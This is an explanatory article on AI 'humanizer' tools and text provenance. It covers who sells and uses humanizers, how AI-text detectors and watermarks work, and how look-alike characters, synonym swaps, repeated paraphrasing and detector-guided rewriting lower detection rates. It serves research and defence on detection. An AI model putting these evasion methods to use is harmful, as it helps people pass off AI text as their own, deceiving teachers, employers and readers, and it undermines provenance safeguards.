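# AI humanizers and text provenance: how tools that hide AI authorship work and what they do to detection, watermarks and disclosure rules

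## What are AI humanizers, and who sells and uses them?

AI humanizers are tools that rewrite AI-generated text so that detection software, and often human readers, will take it for a person's work. Most are websites where a user pastes in a passage from a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and copies out a reworded version. Undetectable AI, one of the best known, opened in May 2023, four months after the detector GPTZero, and many rivals have followed. All of them weaken text provenance, meaning reliable information about where a text came from and how it was made.

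A student might ask a chatbot for 1,500 words on the causes of the First World War, run the draft through a humanizer, paste the result into a document and submit it as their own.

A chatbot writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At many steps, several tokens would work about equally well, a freedom researchers call entropy. The company behind the chatbot can use this freedom to favor some tokens over others in a statistical pattern, called a text watermark, that only someone with the matching key can read. Anthropic and OpenAI both began watermarking text in 2026.

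The company could also provide the essay as a file with signed metadata, a record of which system produced the file and when, with a cryptographic signature that makes any later change detectable. But the record is stored alongside the text in the file, so it isn't copied when the student copies the text. Signed metadata is much less useful for text than for photographs because people share photographs as files but mostly share prose by copying the words.

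An AI detector needs no key or file. It estimates from the wording alone whether a text is AI-generated and returns a score. This makes it easy to use on any text, but the result is hard to dispute or prove. Unlike a plagiarism checker, which can show the copied source next to the student's paragraph, an AI detector has no source to show, as Foltýnek and Newton (2025) point out in *What Does YouTube Advise Students About Bypassing AI-Text Detection Tools?* A teacher who confronts a student therefore has only the score.

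The humanizer rewrites the draft before these checks. It replaces many of the tokens that carried the watermark and changes the stylistic patterns that a detector scores. By the time the essay reaches the university, the metadata is gone and the watermark may be too faint to read.

### Error rates

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define the false positive rate as the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly classes as AI-generated, and the false negative rate as the share of AI-generated texts that it wrongly classes as human. The detection rate, the share of AI-generated texts that the detector catches, is 100% minus the false negative rate.

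These rates depend on the threshold chosen for flagging a text as AI, since most detectors give a score between 0 and 1. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human text, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text above a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

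A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many AI-polished texts. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash polish 306 research paper abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots could have edited them. They then tested the originals and polished versions with two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, at a threshold of 0.50. Neither detector flagged any originals. Pangram's AUROC was 0.98, close to perfect, yet it flagged only 64% of the polished versions. GPTZero's was 0.92, and it flagged 38%. Both detectors generally scored polished abstracts higher than originals, but many of the polished abstracts still scored below the threshold.

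Even a small false positive rate also produces many wrong flags when a detector checks millions of papers. The strictest limit on that rate that Jabarian and Imas consider is 0.5%. Turnitin, whose software universities use to check for plagiarism, claimed that its AI detector had checked 200 million student papers in its first year. If humans had written all of them, a rate of 0.5% would have produced a million wrong flags.

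### What is on sale

The oldest products are general paraphrasers, which reword a text while keeping its meaning. People use them for ordinary tasks such as shortening a clumsy sentence or avoiding a repeated phrase. The writing assistant Grammarly, which began 17 years ago as a spelling and grammar checker, has a paraphraser that will instantly rewrite any published text a student pastes in, according to The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a New York Times report that the Malaysian paper reprinted. Grammarly now also has a humanizing feature.

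Dedicated humanizers do much the same work as paraphrasing tools, but they are sold as a way to avoid AI detection, under names such as Undetectable AI, BypassGPT and StealthGPT. The two groups differ more in marketing than in method, so a university that bans "humanizers" but permits "paraphrasing tools" would have trouble telling them apart.

Some users buy nothing and instead give a chatbot a stock instruction to write less like a machine, which they reuse for each assignment. Foltýnek and Newton searched YouTube in July 2024 for advice on getting past AI detectors and analysed 82 videos aimed at university students. The most popular, with almost 780,000 views, offered such an instruction. This method involves no humanizer vendor that a regulator or app store could pressure.

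Many teachers now check a document's version history, where a thousand words that appear all at once look like a paste from a chatbot. Autotypers avoid this pattern by entering prepared text into the document at a human pace, with made-up typos and corrections. The Star reported that one autotyper, Dripwriter, advertises "believable typos and fixes". Another, Grubby AI, combines autotyping with humanizing.

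Watermark removers are the newest humanizers, and a cluster of them appeared in August 2026. Older vendors have also added watermark removal, and one subscription business can now cover nearly every category above. StealthGPT claims, in notices above Gherman's *Is Pangram AI Detector Accurate?* (2026) on its blog, that its rewriting now "automatically" strips the watermarks of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The notices include no test results. They also advertise an autotyper for the Chrome browser, a WordPress plugin and a connection that lets people humanize text from inside Claude.

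### Where they came from

Rewriting text to fool software is older than chatbots. Website owners used article spinning to get around search engines, which tended to filter out duplicate pages. A program swapped in synonyms, or chose at random among marked alternatives for each phrase, to turn one existing article into dozens of superficially different ones. The results were often poor, because a simple program that treats "good" as a synonym for "great" will turn "Great Britain" into "Good Britain". Students used the same tools to hide copied passages from plagiarism checkers.

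Spinning only had to break the match with a known source, so the output could read badly and still succeed. A humanizer has a harder job because the detector assesses the style of the whole text instead of comparing it with a particular source. In this respect, its closer ancestor is adversarial stylometry, the practice of altering one's writing to hide who wrote it. This suited whistleblowers, activists and anonymous writers, as well as forgers and fraudsters. As early as 2000, researchers were discussing machine translation as a way to remove an author's habits, though the software of the time was too crude to do it well.

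Researchers in that field ask whether a rewriting method hides the telltale features, preserves the meaning, and produces text that looks normal enough not to arouse suspicion. Improving one of these tends to worsen the others. Humanizers involve the same tradeoff, but they rewrite far better than the tools researchers had in 2000, because language models produce fluent paraphrases cheaply.

ChatGPT was released in November 2022. On 3 January 2023 Edward Tian, an undergraduate at Princeton, launched GPTZero, which crashed under about 30,000 uses in its first week. At first it measured a text's perplexity, which is how surprising the text is to a language model, and how much its sentences varied. Bars Juhasz, a doctoral student at Loughborough University, launched Undetectable AI with Christian Perry and Devan Leos on 1 May. That autumn GPTZero replaced its two original measures with a classifier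 trained on millions of documents. By July 2024 it had 4 million users, up from 1 million a year before.

### The size of the business

Precise counts of these tools are unreliable. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new detection method, lists 16 commercial humanizers, but the names lead to only 13 different websites. Two of the names belong to one vendor, HIX, and at least one address appears to be a mistake. The list also omits Grubby AI, Grammarly and several others. New entrants need little capital. The Star reported that Typeflo, an autotyper, was a teenager's project. The app disappeared after a parent learned from reporters how large its social media presence was.

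Website traffic gives a better sense of scale. The October 2025 figures below come from *AI Content Detector Traffic Rankings* (2025), compiled by the software directory Creati.ai, and the November figures come from Exploding Topics' *Most Popular Writing and Editing Services Websites in the World* (2025). Both sets are estimates, and Creati.ai's are the weaker. Differences between the columns may reflect different methods as much as a change in visits.

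| Site | Main offer | Visits, October 2025 | Visits, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGPT | Detector | 28.9 million | 30.1 million |
| GPTZero | Detector | 16.9 million | 14.9 million |
| Undetectable AI | Humanizer and detector | – | 6.6 million |
| Originality | Detector | 2.1 million | – |
| Walter AI | Humanizer | 1.2 million | – |
| GPTinf | Humanizer | 1.0 million | – |
| BypassGPT | Humanizer | 1.0 million | – |

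The detectors draw far more visits than the humanizers. Teachers are not the detectors' only visitors, because students also scan their own work before handing it in, to see what a teacher's software might flag.

Undetectable AI advertised more than 22 million users in March 2026, according to Karr and colleagues. Since the site gets 6.6 million visits a month, that figure probably counts everyone who has ever tried it. It is nearly useless as a measure of current customers.

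Premium tools cost students about $10 to $20 a month, according to The Star. Undetectable AI promises to refund what a customer paid for a rewrite if a detector flags the output as not human. This promise costs the firm little because rewrites are inexpensive, customers have to notice the flag and ask for a refund, and a student who fails a course because of the flag gets back only the price of the rewrite.

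Several firms make money both from checking for AI text and from helping users disguise it. Undetectable AI runs a detector that it claims is more than 99% accurate. When the journalist David Gewirtz tried it in 2025, it rated a piece of human writing 60% likely to be AI and three AI samples at least 75% likely to be human. He tested only four texts, but the results cast doubt on the advertised figure. Scribbr, which sells proofreading and citation help to students, offers an *AI Humanizer* alongside an AI detector and a plagiarism checker. Grammarly offers professors an "authorship" tool that examines a document's history, while students can use Grammarly to generate an essay, humanize it and replace phrases that might set off a detector.

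Constantin (2026) notes in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* that GPTZero, an AI detector, can also write a full paper, with citations, in seconds. Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, bought GPTZero in June 2026. That same month, Superhuman's head of education, Jenny Maxwell, described the race between detection and evasion as "ultimately, a dead end". Even if she is right, a company that sells to both sides can profit from the race for some time, because better detection gives students a reason to pay for a scan or a rewrite, and better evasion gives schools a reason to pay for a better detector.

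Much of the advertising looks like ordinary social media posts or product reviews. In one TikTok video, Carter Smith, an influencer with 6.5 million followers on the platform, shows how Grubby AI can make a ChatGPT essay look as though a person wrote it. The video isn't labeled as an ad, though Smith had earlier identified himself as a paid partner of the app. Constantin cites a Times report that a marketer invented a teaching assistant on TikTok to promote GPTZero to students. Humanizer vendors also publish reviews of detectors. Gherman's post on the blog of StealthGPT, which sells a tool for evading detectors, tests Pangram's accuracy claims and gathers complaints about its false positives. The complaints may be fair, but StealthGPT profits when readers believe them.

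Foltýnek and Newton excluded sponsored videos, short clips and videos without a usable English transcript from their YouTube sample. The remaining videos still had about 6.4 million views in total. Half had fewer than about 17,500 views each, so a few popular videos account for most of the views. View counts don't show how many people use humanizers, and one person may watch several videos. But the sample dates from mid-2024 and covers one platform, so it is weak evidence of the reach of such advice today, which is likely to be larger.

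### Who uses them, and why

Vendors market humanizers most openly to students, and surveys show that many students use AI. A 2024 Pew survey found that 26% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, twice the share of the year before, according to The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025). By mid-2026, surveys found that about two-thirds of American students regularly used AI for schoolwork. A survey researcher told the Miami Herald in 2026 that unpublished data from that year showed use at 80%. Foltýnek and Newton cite a survey in which around 90% of university students reported using AI in their assessments. These surveys covered different populations and asked different questions, so their figures can't be combined into a single trend.

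Dishonest use is much harder to measure. The Star reported that about 9% of students in one large study admitted outright cheating, and Maxwell guessed that cheating makes up about 10% of student AI use. Students have reason to under-report cheating, and Superhuman has reason to guess low. In a College Board survey, three-quarters of professors said their students were using AI to write, and more than 90% worried about plagiarism and dishonesty. None of these figures measures how many people use humanizers, so estimating from them how many students humanize their essays would be guesswork.

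Students are unsure where cheating begins. One told Fortune (2025) that she wondered whether it was cheating to write an essay in her own words and then ask ChatGPT how to improve it. Her course rules prohibited using AI "to write essays and to form thoughts", but did not make clear whether she could ask it for feedback. Students also said that they avoid asking because admitting to any AI use could mark them as cheats. They may therefore use a humanizer to hide AI use that their teacher would have allowed.

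Search marketers use humanizers to publish in volume. StealthGPT's WordPress plugin generates or humanizes an article and saves it to the site as a draft ready to publish, and Foltýnek and Newton had to filter out evasion videos aimed at marketers. These customers are the successors to the article spinners. It is unclear whether they need the product. Google said in January 2024 that it had no policy against AI-generated articles as such, because it looked at quality and not at how they were produced. Marketers who pay to disguise AI text may be trying to avoid a penalty that does not exist, or objections from readers and clients.

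The evidence that job applicants use humanizers is indirect. Tian reported in 2024 that hiring managers and recruiters were adopting GPTZero, partly to check cover letters. Applicants who draft letters with a chatbot then have the same reason as students to disguise them, and less chance to explain themselves if a detector flags their writing. How many applicants disguise their letters is unknown.

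The remaining users fear being falsely accused of using AI. Vendors have noticed them. In November 2026 Colorado State University's student newspaper, The Rocky Mountain Collegian, ran a sponsored article, *How to Make Sure Your Own Writing Doesn’t Get Flagged as AI* (2026), which opens with a student who wrote every word of an essay and hears from a professor that a detector flagged it. The fear has a basis. High school, college and graduate students told reporters in 2025 that they were persistently anxious about such accusations, and the Miami Herald found that lawyers now specialise in defending students against AI charges.

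Whether a humanizer helps these people depends on whether they used AI. Karr and colleagues also ran their untouched abstracts from 2013 to 2015 through Undetectable AI. Neither detector had flagged any of the 306 before the rewrite, but afterwards Pangram flagged one and GPTZero four. Writers who had used no AI would have paid for a tool that slightly raised their risk of being flagged, though this test covered published English abstracts, not student essays. People who wrote their own text and let a model polish it do have an incentive to use a humanizer, because Pangram flagged 80% of polished abstracts from 2023 to 2025 but under 4% once Undetectable AI had rewritten them.

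## How do detectors recognise AI text that carries no watermark?

AI detectors work in one of two ways. Statistical detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text's words are. Trained classifiers learn the difference between human and AI writing from large sets of labeled examples. Many of the best-known early detectors were statistical, and popular explanations of AI detection still describe them, but the leading commercial products are now trained classifiers.

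### Perplexity and burstiness

A language model works through a text from left to right and gives every possible next token a probability. A statistical detector takes the probability of the token that actually came next, does the same at every step, and combines the results into one number, usually perplexity. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

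Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, which gives a perplexity of 2.8. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. If a writer replaces the two 0.25 tokens with unusual ones with probabilities of 0.01 each, perplexity rises to 14.1.

Chatbots favor likely tokens, so their text usually has lower perplexity than human writing. The detector rarely has access to the model that wrote the text, so it measures perplexity with another model. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) used much older models to score answers by ChatGPT and Mistral 7B and reported an AUROC of about 0.91. That is far better than guessing, though both chatbots are now dated.

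Human text can have low perplexity too. The Declaration of Independence is in the training data of most language models, so they predict its words easily and a perplexity detector tends to flag it as AI-written. Emi and Spero (2024) use this example in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* to explain why their company, Pangram Labs, chose a different method. Simple vocabulary also lowers perplexity, which is probably one reason early detectors wrongly flagged the work of many non-native writers.

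The first version of GPTZero combined perplexity with "burstiness". Emi and Spero define this as the variation of perplexity across a text, while *DAMASHA* (2025), a paper on detecting mixed human and AI text, describes it as variation in sentence length and structure. Both definitions rest on the assumption that people mix plain sentences with surprising ones and chatbots write more evenly. If two essays have the same average perplexity, the one that swings between very predictable and very odd sentences looks more human. Burstiness is still useful alongside other measures. Baidya and colleagues built a classifier from more than 60 measures of style, and the variation in perplexity between sentences was one of the two most informative.

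### DetectGPT and Binoculars

Perplexity alone can't separate text that is predictable because a chatbot wrote it from text that is predictable because its subject is simple. DetectGPT, published in 2023, tries to do so by changing the wording slightly and measuring whether the text becomes more or less probable. A chatbot has already picked high-probability tokens, so almost any small change makes its text less probable. Changes to a person's wording are more likely to raise the probability in some cases and lower it in others.

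DetectGPT uses one model to make many slightly altered copies of a text and another to calculate the log-probability of the original and of each copy. It then subtracts the copies' average from the original's value. If the original is at −200 and the copies average −215, the gap is 15, which suggests that AI wrote the text. If a human text is at −260 and its copies average −262, the gap is only 2. The method is slow because one document can need a hundred copies. A successor, Fast-DetectGPT, avoids the rewriting by comparing each token with alternatives that a model could have chosen.

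Binoculars (2024) compares two closely related models, typically a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions. *MASH* (2026) describes its score as the ratio of perplexity to cross-perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising the text is to one model. Cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model's predictions for the same text are to the other, which gives a baseline for how unpredictable a machine's text would be at that point. A strange subject raises both numbers, so a chatbot's essay about it can still have a low ratio, while a human writer tends to add surprises that raise only the perplexity.

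These methods now do very badly in demanding conditions. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tested detectors on passages that language models wrote to fill gaps in mathematical papers, using the rest of each paper as a guide to style. With each detector set to a false positive rate of 0.1%, Binoculars caught 0.1% of the prose that five frontier models wrote when the text was extracted from PDFs, which is no better than flagging passages at random. Fast-DetectGPT caught 0.6%.

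Ordinary prose is easier to classify. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) tested Fast-DetectGPT on news, reviews, stories and web articles. It separated fully AI-generated texts from all others with 91% accuracy, though without such a strict limit on false positives. Some researchers are still improving the statistical approach. Bao and colleagues' method, Triospect, uses a language model to make two versions of a text, one that keeps its ideas but not its style and one that keeps its style but not its ideas. It then scores both versions along with the original, because text rewritten to disguise its style may still show traces of AI authorship in its ideas.

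### Trained classifiers

Training a classifier starts with texts whose origin is known. Emi and Spero assembled about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT. For each document they used in training, a language model wrote a "synthetic mirror", a text on the same topic and of about the same length. The mirror of a restaurant review, for example, would be a review with the same star rating.

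Pairing stops the classifier from learning shortcuts. If all the AI texts were long essays about technology and all the human ones were short restaurant reviews, the classifier could tell them apart perfectly by length and topic alone. Emi and Spero also removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay". During training, the classifier gives each text a score, and the training program adjusts the classifier whenever the score is far from the correct label.

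After about 40,000 examples for each type of writing, adding more at random stopped helping, because most texts were already easy to classify. Emi and Spero therefore looked for hard ones. They ran the partly trained classifier over their human documents, collected those it wrongly flagged as AI, and generated a mirror for each. They then retrained the classifier with these pairs added, and repeated the process until it stopped improving. The false positive rate on held-out human documents fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. But student writing, which universities care about most, was among the least represented types. The collection had only 23,000 pieces of it, too few for this kind of search, compared with 15 million reviews.

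GPTZero is now a trained classifier too, so criticisms of perplexity don't automatically apply to it. Some papers, including *DAMASHA*, still describe it by its original measures.

The newest classifiers are large language models. Huang and colleagues took Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, added a layer that outputs the probability that AI wrote a passage, and trained it on their paired texts. At the same false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 92% of the frontier models' prose, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 25%. A chatbot's style evidently involves much more than a few overused words. Pangram 4, released in July 2026, is also built on an open language model, according to *Pangram 4* (Utomo, 2026), a review on an AI writing company's blog.

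Classifiers have traditionally been less accurate on unfamiliar text. Baidya and colleagues trained five classifiers on one set of question-and-answer texts and tested them on another. All five were nearly perfect on the kind of text they were trained on, with an AUROC of at least 0.994, but all did worse on the new set. Commercial detectors are trained on a much wider range of writing. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one in 24,000, and a false negative rate of 0.34%.

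An outside check supports the first of those figures. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period that the study treated as free of AI text. The detector flagged two pages, and the company's rate would predict about one. This test doesn't measure how often the detector misses AI text.

They also can't show how it classifies what people write now. Huang and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee that text posted online since 2022 was written entirely by people, so most detectors learn human style from older writing. If people have since picked up habits from chatbots, a detector could mistake their writing for AI text.

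### Short and long texts

Detectors are less reliable on short texts. In the four-token example, two unusual words raised perplexity fivefold. In a 1,000-token essay with the same starting perplexity, the same two changes would raise it only from 2.83 to 2.85. As a rule of thumb, quadrupling a text's length halves the random variation in its average score. Trained classifiers also do worse on short passages, which contain fewer of the patterns they have learned to recognize. Pangram 4 requires at least 50 words, according to Utomo.

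Pangram 4 divides a long document into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, scores each token, averages the scores where windows overlap, and then smooths the labels into runs of at least about two sentences. A sentence's label therefore depends partly on the sentences around it. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), a French study of Pangram 4.1, found that identical sentences changed category when the surrounding text changed. In another trial, Pangram rated an article as 93% human even though it openly quoted many passages from ChatGPT, some of them in segments that Pangram classed as human with high confidence. A handful of documents can't establish an error rate, but teachers should be wary of treating the highlight on a single sentence as evidence that AI wrote it.

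### Choosing a threshold

Huang and colleagues found that the choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of detector. With its default labels, Pangram 4 flagged only 32% of the mathematical proofs that frontier models wrote. When they set their own threshold on its underlying score, allowing a false positive rate of 0.1%, Pangram 4 caught 66%. The 66% figure is approximate because they set the threshold using 3,000 human passages, and 0.1% of those is only three. Pangram also excludes mathematical prompts from its own evaluation.

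A cautious default makes sense for a product that teachers use to accuse students, because a false accusation can derail an innocent student's studies, while a missed essay lets one student get away with using AI. A researcher estimating how much of the web is AI-generated can accept more false flags, because they harm no individual and the researcher can correct the estimate for them.

The right threshold also depends on how common AI text is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 200 of 1,000 essays are AI-generated, it flags 180 of them along with 8 human essays, so about 4% of its flags are wrong. If only 10 are AI-generated, the same detector flags 9 of them and about 10 human essays, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

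A single threshold also gives different false positive rates for different kinds of writing. In *Pangram 3.3*, Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report a rate of 0.02% for academic writing in English and 0.49% for poetry, and warn that bullet points, technical manuals and dense equations are also more likely to be wrongly flagged than normal prose. The rate probably varies between individuals too. A student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's may be flagged repeatedly, so five flags on that student's essays are much weaker evidence than five independent tests would be.

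### Text by both a person and a chatbot

Pangram did not flag 36% of Karr and colleagues' polished abstracts. Whether that was an error depends on whether a polished abstract counts as AI text, which can't be determined from the wording.

Thai and colleagues distinguish text in which a person and a chatbot write separate paragraphs from text that a person writes and a chatbot rewords. In the first case, every word has one author, and a detector can look for the boundary. In the second, the ideas are the person's and the phrasing is the chatbot's, so no word has a single correct label. The second case is common. They cite an OpenAI study in which about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT were to change the user's own text.

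A detector that only chooses between human and AI must give texts with some AI involvement one label or the other. Thai and colleagues looked for the best thresholds on the 2025 version of Pangram, whose scores ran from 0 to 1. The best threshold was 0.001 for separating purely human texts from those with any AI involvement, and 0.998 for separating fully AI-generated texts from everything else. Pangram gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1, so the scores barely showed how much a chatbot had changed.

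Their alternative, EditLens, estimates how much AI has edited a text. They had chatbots edit human texts using 303 instructions and measured how far each result had moved from the original in meaning or phrasing. They trained a model to predict that distance from the edited text alone. It sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for GPTZero and 73% for Pangram. Most of the team worked at Pangram, and they had trained EditLens on texts of the same kind as the test set. Its performance fell somewhat on emails and on text from a model missing from its training data.

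Distance is also an imperfect measure of how much AI contributed. One of the two measures that Thai and colleagues used ignores deletions, so an essay that a chatbot halved by cutting sentences would count as unchanged. Light editing, meanwhile, can leave conspicuous traces. A student who asks only for smoother transitions can end up with some of the most recognizable words in AI prose. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text.

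### How current products grade AI assistance

In December 2025, Pangram adopted the EditLens approach and introduced four grades: fully human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully AI-generated (Pangram, 2025). In version 3.3, from May 2026, the boundaries between the grades were scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

Pangram 4 labels each passage as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. Utomo reports that a document counts as human if at least 90% of its characters are in passages labelled human, as AI if at least 80% are in passages labelled AI-generated, and as mixed otherwise. GPTZero also has a mixed category, but Thai and colleagues object that a single category does not distinguish a corrected comma from a complete rewrite.

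Pangram 4 scores a passage by adding the probability that it is AI-generated to half the probability that it is AI-assisted. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean that the passage is almost certainly human writing with AI edits, or that it is equally likely to be purely human or purely AI, so it does not necessarily mean a 50% chance that the writer used AI.

Users can also set their own thresholds. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used Pangram 3.3 to divide books into sections and counted every section that the detector did not label as human. It classed books as having "light" AI text if these made up no more than 25% of their sections, and "substantial" AI text if they made up more. Under that rule, a book that someone wrote alone and then had a chatbot lightly edit throughout could count as having substantial AI text.

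## How does rewriting make AI text look human to a detector?

A rewriting tool succeeds if it moves a detector's score across the threshold between AI and human. The crudest tools change characters or swap individual words. Stronger ones reword whole passages, and the strongest use a detector's scores to decide which wording to keep.

### Changing characters and words

The Cyrillic letter "а" looks identical to the Latin "a" on most screens, but computers store them as different characters. If a tool swaps enough look-alikes into an essay, the detector's language model receives rare fragments in place of ordinary words, even though the text looks unchanged to a reader. Invisible "zero-width" characters between letters have a similar effect. Both tricks change the tokens, so they distort every measure the detector calculates from them.

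Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, measured how well such tricks worked on the detectors of the time. They had 11 language models write eight kinds of text, from recipes to news articles, and applied 11 attacks, producing more than 6 million texts. They then tested 12 detectors, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. The table shows the detection rates of six of them. RADAR is a classifier that its developers trained alongside a paraphraser, GLTR is an older statistical detector, and RoBERTa-Large is a classifier that OpenAI trained on the output of its 2019 model GPT-2.

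| Detector | Unaltered AI text | Look-alike letters | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 85.0% | 9.3% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 37.7% | 43.5% | 80.3% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 59.3% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 66.2% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| GLTR | 62.6% | 24.3% | 31.2% | 47.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 56.7% | 21.3% | 79.4% | 72.9% |

The effect of an attack depends on the detector. Replacing words with synonyms nearly halved the detection rate of Binoculars but made AI text easier for RoBERTa-Large to catch. Dugan and colleagues suggest that the synonyms, which came from a language model of the same period as GPT-2, made the texts more like RoBERTa-Large's training data.

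Character tricks are easy to reverse. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, repeated the 11 attacks on nine research detectors and then cleaned the altered texts with software that deletes invisible characters and converts look-alikes back to Latin letters. Where the attack had inserted invisible characters, deleting them restored 97% of the documents exactly, and all nine detectors performed as well as they had before the attack. Training detectors to handle the attacks works less well than cleaning the text. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) reports on a competition whose entrants could study the code for every attack in advance, and look-alike letters still produced the lowest score, 49.2%. GPTZero was probably already cleaning its input in 2024, which would explain why look-alikes hardly affected it.

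Detectors that don't clean the text first can also harm people who used no AI. Shill and Nandi set a simple probability-based detector to flag 1% of human texts. When they added invisible characters to human texts, it flagged 98%. That is a worst case, because the attack puts a hidden character after roughly every second letter, far more than a writer would pick up by copying from a web page.

Cleaning the text can't undo synonym swaps, because the replacements are ordinary words. The synonym attack in the same study changed about a fifth of the words and cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%, at a false positive rate of 1%. The attack works by raising perplexity, since a synonym is usually less likely than the word the chatbot chose. Trained classifiers use many other features of style, so their AUROC barely changed, although RADAR's detection rate still fell from 24% to 16%.

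The texts with synonyms stayed closer in meaning to the originals than paraphrased versions did, according to an automatic measure. But a good average score can hide individual errors. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) gives the example of replacing "test" with "examination", which works for a school test but not for a pregnancy test. The paper also found that cleaning the text does little against synonyms.

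### Paraphrasing whole passages

A paraphraser changes sentence structure as well as words. Krishna, Song and colleagues built the best-known early example, DIPPER, and described it in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). They trained it on 6.3 million pairs of passages from foreign novels with more than one English translation, because two translators' versions of a paragraph are paraphrases of each other. They also shuffled the sentences in one version of each pair so that DIPPER learned to reorder a passage as well as reword it.

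They then ran DIPPER once over 300-token passages by a version of GPT-2, with DetectGPT set to a false positive rate of 1%. DetectGPT caught 70.3% of the original passages, 28.7% after the lightest rewriting and 4.6% after the heaviest. DIPPER had replaced many of the high-probability GPT-2 tokens that DetectGPT relies on.

Across three source models, between 88% and 99% of DIPPER's paraphrases kept at least as much of the original meaning as a typical human paraphrase, according to an automatic measure. DIPPER's success against the other detectors is less impressive because some of them caught little AI text even before paraphrasing. GPTZero's detection rate fell from 13.9% to 1.2%, which is about what random flagging would achieve. The rate for OpenAI's classifier fell from 21.6% to 14.8%, and OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

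DIPPER is much less effective against newer detectors. When Shill and Nandi tested it in 2026, Binoculars' detection rate fell only from 74% to 68%, and its AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94.

Paraphrasing can make a detector catch fewer AI texts even as its AUROC rises. Suppose human texts score about 5 and the threshold is 10. If seven of ten AI texts score 15 and the other three score 0, the detector catches seven and its AUROC is about 0.7. If paraphrasing then moves six of the ten to 11 and four to 9, the detector catches only six, but its AUROC is close to 1 because all ten now score higher than nearly all the human texts. DIPPER seems to have had a similar effect, making the AI texts more uniform by adding its own style to all of them.

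It added that style to human writing too. At the same threshold, Binoculars wrongly flagged 14% of the human texts that DIPPER had paraphrased, compared with 1% of the originals.

### When rewriting makes text easier to detect

Baidya and colleagues found a stronger version of this effect in March 2026. They had a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrite 200 AI answers from each of two question-and-answer collections, first lightly and then heavily, and scored the results with five trained classifiers. Light rewriting raised the AUROC in nine of the ten comparisons. In the tenth, it fell from 0.990 to 0.951, although the paper says the AUROC rose "without exception". Some of the gains were too small to mean much, such as a rise from 0.990 to 0.991, but another classifier went from 0.954 to 0.985.

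They attribute this to the small model adding its own patterns to those already in the text. Heavy rewriting did help, lowering the AUROC in eight of the ten comparisons to between 0.86 and 0.96. On one collection, the most resistant classifier still caught 91% of the heavily rewritten texts, while the weakest caught 67.5%. The heavy version also had a chattier tone and could include small grammatical mistakes, which might lower a student's marks.

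Rewriting can make AI text easier to detect, and perplexity helps to explain why. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025), the original AI texts had a mean perplexity of 14.9, almost the same as the 15.0 of the human texts. When Llama 3, a newer model than many of those that wrote the originals, paraphrased them in the ordinary way, their perplexity dropped to 9.3, which means they became more predictable. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.87. A student who asks a chatbot to reword another chatbot's essay may also make it easier to detect.

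### Repeated paraphrasing

An obvious response is to paraphrase the text again. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, had one Llama 2 model paraphrase another's texts five times in a row. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best version of DetectGPT caught 61% of the original texts, 20% after one round of paraphrasing and 6% after five. The detection rate of OpenAI's RoBERTa-Large fell less, from 65% to 60% and then to 52%. MAGE, a classifier trained on text from many models, caught 46% of the originals and between 40% and 43% after each of the five rounds.

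Most of the benefit came from the first round. Later rounds probably add less because the paraphraser is mostly rewording text that is already in its own style. They also distort the content more. In a separate test with 20 passages, human raters used a scale of 1 to 5 to score how well the paraphrases kept the content, where 4 meant that some minor factual details had changed. The average fell from 4.37 after one round to 3.85 after five. Krishna and colleagues had warned that repeated paraphrasing would move a text too far from its original meaning.

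### Rewriting guided by a detector's score

A tool with access to a detector can test several rewrites and keep the one that looks most human. When Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased GPT-2 texts once, the detection rate of RoBERTa-Large, a detector, fell from 100% to about 92%. When they made ten paraphrases of each text and kept the one with the lowest detector score, the rate fell to 80%.

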